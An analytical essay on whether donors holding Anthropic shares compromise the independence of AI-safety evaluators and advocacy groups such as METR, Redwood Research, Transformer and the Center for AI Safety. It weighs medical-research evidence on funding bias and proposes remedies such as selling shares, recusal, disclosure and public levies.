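A pause that bound every developer would probably lower Anthropic's share price, because investors are paying for growth. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz nevertheless called for the industry to slow down. A pause by Anthropic alone would be worse for its shareholders, since customers could move to OpenAI or Google. Many safety researchers also dislike that idea, because it might leave less careful companies in the lead. A donor who opposes a pause by Anthropic alone could therefore be protecting an investment or acting on this safety concern. Neither motive for opposing a lone pause explains why Coefficient Giving refuses to fund PauseAI US, which wants every developer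 to stop. Holly Elmore blames Anthropic's interests, but a grantmaker may also doubt a group's tactics or its chances of success. It would help to know whether Coefficient Giving has supported other groups that want a general halt.

Strict rules can help or hurt an AI company's shareholders. A law requiring tests that Anthropic already runs costs it little and may burden its rivals more, whereas a government power to suspend models directly threatens its sales. In the dispute over Anthropic's draft bill, Encode and Transformer took the side that was worse for the investors who support them.

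The conflict of interest is sharpest when an evaluation could hurt the company. If a report on a dangerous Anthropic model knocked 2% off the share price, a donor with $10 billion in Anthropic shares would lose $200 million, more than five times Coefficient Giving's $36 million grant to Redwood Research. A damaging report about OpenAI might make the same donor richer. A test for bias should therefore compare how a group treats Anthropic with how it treats competitors, not only count its criticisms of Anthropic.

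Selling the shares would end the conflict of interest, but a planned sale makes it worse until the sale happens, because bad news shortly beforehand could lower the price. Many employees cannot sell most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so prospective donors have the most to lose from a critical report in the months before then.

### Whether funding changes findings without instructions

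Medical researchers have studied this question longest. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device studies with other studies. The manufacturer-funded studies reported favourable results for the product about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. They were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

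Competent and honest researchers can produce results that please their funders without being told what to find. A drug company, for example, can test its drug against a weak competitor, choose a dose that makes it look better, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

Companies also fund much AI research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites earlier work in which a large majority of the computer science professors sampled had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. It also reports that five of the 17 authors of an article urging governments to demand strong evidence before making far-reaching AI rules had not disclosed ties to companies such as Meta and Databricks. The 17 later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

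The medical evidence applies most directly to cases like this one, in which the companies under discussion pay the researchers. It applies less well to METR or Redwood. A drug maker chooses the trial, owns the product and gains if the product passes, whereas a foundation with Anthropic shares doesn't design METR's tests and says it wants to know if a model is dangerous. Casper and colleagues describe industries that pay to create doubt and delay regulation, as tobacco companies did, while most groups with effective altruist donors ask governments to act sooner.

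Bias is more likely to affect which subjects get funded than what the research finds. A funder with Anthropic shares might approve research on making models safer to sell more readily than research on shutting them down. Karnofsky has argued for work that lets companies reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down". This has a practical advantage, because companies are more likely to adopt such measures. But a shareholder would also prefer this research, and a review of individual findings would not detect that preference. One way to look for it would be to compare the grant applications that Coefficient Giving rejected with those it accepted.

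### METR and the word "payroll"

Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is wrong if he meant it literally. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It added that it usually applies tighter limits and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which combines gifts from many donors. METR's stated minimum rules would still let it accept gifts from ordinary engineers at Anthropic. It should publish its stricter practice as a rule before those engineers can sell their shares.

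METR's recent work gives a better idea of its independence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published two weeks before the listing, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

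Of the two assessments, the finding that Anthropic had understated a risk in its own report is the stronger evidence against Bass. It could only embarrass the company, just as Anthropic was trying to persuade the public to trust its disclosures. A doubling in the speed of progress alarms people who worry about AI, but an investor might see it as a reason to buy. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended listing document that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so METR may have had no part in the decision.

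METR depends on Anthropic more for access than for money. In October Anthropic gave six of METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In the November assessment, it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it thought that evidence could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the central finding. An evaluator that lost its access would have little to publish about unreleased models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company regardless of who funds it.

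OpenAI reduced this problem slightly in mid-November when it announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups. METR could now lose access to one developer and keep working with another. A law guaranteeing qualified evaluators access would protect it better, because no developer could then withdraw access after a harsh report.

### Redwood Research and the Tarbell Center

Redwood Research depends much more plainly on Coefficient Giving. Stan says it relies on the $36 million grant, and few other funders could replace that sum quickly. Its best-known recent work was for OpenAI, which brought in Redwood and one other group to investigate after the Hugging Face breach. Redwood's main supporter was a donor with shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief competitor, so any bias would more likely have made the investigators too hard on OpenAI than too soft.

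OpenAI knew the field well when it chose Redwood, and presumably would not have invited investigators it thought were working for Anthropic. Redwood's researchers also collaborate with both companies. In December 2026, they and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a theoretical paper on how traits spread during training. These ties may make Redwood's researchers considerate towards both developers, which is a different problem from favouring one. Comparing Redwood's findings with those of the other investigators would test for favouritism directly.

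The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and pays for newsroom reporters to cover AI, faces a similar accusation about the press. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, argues that Anthropic's allies back organisations that warn the public about AI. Tarbell takes no corporate money from companies that build frontier AI and does not currently take personal donations from their employees. On this point its policy is stricter than METR's stated minimum. But Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, and Longview Philanthropy has given to Tarbell.

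"Allies" is a fair word for Moskovitz as an investor, but it obscures his disagreement with Anthropic about slowing down. Transformer doesn't seem protective of the company either. It criticised the draft bill, and in March it published a long article about whether Anthropic employees' donations would compromise the groups that judge Anthropic. The article disclosed which of the people and organisations it mentioned had funded Transformer or its publisher. Newspapers that employ Tarbell's fellows should do the same in each relevant article, because few of their readers will know who pays the reporter.

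### The Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist and AI-risk campaigner Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. By 24 November the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which came with the policy Karnofsky had led.

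The center's statement counts against the view that money from effective altruists buys loyalty to Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy was a major donor to the center in 2022 and 2023. However, the center may have needed Open Philanthropy's money less by the time it attacked Anthropic. Transformer found that the center had no published policy on accepting gifts from employees of AI developers. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also has a connection to disclose, since he has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

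Part of the accusation is documented. Anthropic gave up the commitments, and METR's November findings support the claim that AI is speeding up the company's research. The charge of "racing" is harder to establish, because Anthropic argues that a safety-minded developer can influence the others only if it keeps up with them. The statement covered only Anthropic, so it offered no comparison with OpenAI, Google or xAI. Its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and they are unlikely to agree on what a safe company would do instead.

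A day later, Connor Williams applied the criticism to the whole movement. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too entangled with the industry, and too willing to let AI inherit the future, to lead the opposition to it, and that "humanists" should lead it instead. His article appeared in AI Frontiers, a publication connected with the Center for AI Safety, which has also published an essay by Hendrycks against utilitarians at AI companies. The statement and the article should therefore not count as two independent judgements.

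Williams is right that the ties have grown. In 2017 a donor to OpenAI had no stake in it that could fall in value, but by 2026 several of the movement's main donors had fortunes partly in Anthropic shares, and one of its best-known grantmakers worked there. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, reaches a similar view from outside the safety field and is unconvinced by the Amodeis' attempts to distance themselves from effective altruism. However, "too tied to stop it" is a prediction about how people will behave when they have a lot to lose. So far, the people with these ties have disagreed openly about the draft bill and about how fast AI development should go, but none of them has had to choose between a measure that would clearly make AI safer and most of the money they hope to give away.

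### Selling, stepping aside, disclosing and sharing the cost

Selling is the most complete remedy. If the couple's nonprofit sold its Anthropic shares and bought a broad range of other investments, a bad report about Anthropic would barely affect its grants. The nonprofit would give up any further rise in the share price, which could be worth billions of dollars to the charities it supports. Some investors hold shares to influence a company, which is why the Ford Foundation and its partners bought a stake from FTX's bankruptcy estate. ImpactAlpha calculated that their purchase was less than 1% of that sale, and even a holding of 0.8% of Anthropic would give its owner little voting power against the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Losing influence is therefore a weak reason for a funder of watchdogs not to sell. The nonprofit could publish a timetable and sell the same number of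 shares each month, so nobody could suspect it of waiting for good news.

Recusal, in which a person with an interest leaves a decision to someone else, works well for a grant officer whose husband works at Anthropic, but it does little for a foundation with a large part of its money in Anthropic, because any colleague who took over the decision would work for the same foundation. The foundation could instead give a fixed sum, several years in advance, to a separate board whose members own no AI shares. Anthropic already has a similar rule for the trustees who choose many of its directors. It says these trustees "have no financial stake" in the company.

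Disclosure takes almost no effort, and Moskovitz and Tuna could start at once by naming the nonprofit and publishing the size of its holding. Readers could then judge Bass's figures. But someone who learns that a funder owns $10 billion in shares still can't tell how much to discount a grantee's report. Partial disclosure is worse, as the article that Casper and colleagues criticised shows, because a note saying that unnamed authors have unnamed affiliations makes readers suspicious and gives them no way to check.

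A group with many donors can more easily risk offending one of them. An evaluator with five equal funders loses 20% of its budget if one leaves in anger. The protection is weaker if all five made their money at Anthropic, since they would all have an interest in its share price and lose money in the same crash. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They should also avoid relying too heavily on any one company's shares.

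Public funding is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on rich people's choices. Berger, whose grantmaker would lose some influence under such a system, told Semafor of the AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion would raise $65 million a year, nearly twice Redwood's grant, and the same levy on other developers would raise more. But evaluators would then depend on the government, and many have ties to a movement that the Trump administration has attacked. A law would therefore need to fix their funding for several years at a time and stop officials from cutting it after an inconvenient report.
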